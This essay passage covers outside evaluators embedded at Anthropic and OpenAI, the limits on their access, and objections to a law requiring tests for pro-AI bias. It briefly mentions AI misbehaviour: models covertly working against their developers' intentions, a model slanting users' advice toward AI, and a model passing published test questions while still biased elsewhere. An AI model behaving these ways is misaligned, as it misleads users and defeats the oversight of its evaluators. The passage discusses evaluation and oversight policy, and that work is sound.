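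The first dispute was over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

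On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had become the first group to receive employee-like access. METR's six-person team has company computers, office space and internal tools. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require it to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute those removals. Evaluators with less access may still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

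METR's team cannot see customer data. This restriction protects users, but it also excludes the most direct evidence of what Claude tells people about AI. The team could still ask the model matched questions, but outsiders can do that too. The main benefit of embedding evaluators at Anthropic would therefore be to trace a bias to its cause, if they can see training records and earlier versions of the model.

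OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. The table compares the four evaluators' tasks, as described by OpenAI and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Could it find a pro-AI bias? |
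|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Yes, if it decides to test for one |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably OpenAI's monitoring too | Perhaps, if the bias shows up in that run |
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions | Mainly if the bias comes from a hidden aim |
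| **Transluce** | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Indirectly, by pointing out that a test is missing |
| **Goodfire** | Models' internal workings during training | Perhaps, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics argue that the access falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme "much more restrictive". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved, and that no standards for such evaluations exist yet. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent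 at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo says OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

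Evaluators also depend on companies for access and sometimes for money. Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners answer to a public authority, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to evaluate its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

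Employees may also hesitate to help. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

### The case against a new duty

A government could close these gaps by requiring companies to test for pro-AI bias and publish the results. Cost is the weakest objection, at least for large companies. Putting a few thousand matched questions to a model is cheap. Measuring the effect on users costs more, because a trial large enough to detect an effect as small as that of Kalla's covert chatbot would need about 27,200 people. Paying each of them $50 would cost $1.36 million. Large AI companies could easily afford this, but a start-up might not be able to, so the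 law could exempt small developers.

A required test could also give false reassurance. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. A model might pass a published set of questions about careers and still give slanted advice about investments.

How strong the privacy objection is depends on what the law requires. Testing a model with matched questions involves no private conversations, and trials can use volunteers. A duty to monitor what chatbots tell the public would be much more intrusive, because companies would have to analyse people's questions about their work, money and health. Even summaries of these conversations can leak private information. It would be sensible to require tests of the model first, and to examine conversations only if the tests find a problem.

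The most serious objection is that officials could end up policing lawful opinion. Whether a government should subsidise data centres is a political question, so a regulator has no neutral answer to check against. A government that wants rapid AI development could treat criticism of AI as the bias to remove, and one that wants to slow it down could do the same with praise. Either could then influence what millions of people hear about its own policies. In the United States, a law that dictated how AI systems answer such questions would probably also face a free-speech challenge.

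Requiring companies to publish results, but not to reach a particular score, would reduce this danger. They could report how their models compare with several panels of people, and readers could decide which comparison they trust. But the published scores would still pressure companies, which might train their models to treat AI and its alternatives alike even when the facts favour one of them. A model that learned to estimate the same salary for AI jobs and matched jobs would hide the 2.66% difference in the official pay records.

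Questions with recorded answers, such as pay or the number of graduates, are therefore the safest place to start. A regulator could require companies to publish their models' errors on these questions without deciding what anyone should think about AI.
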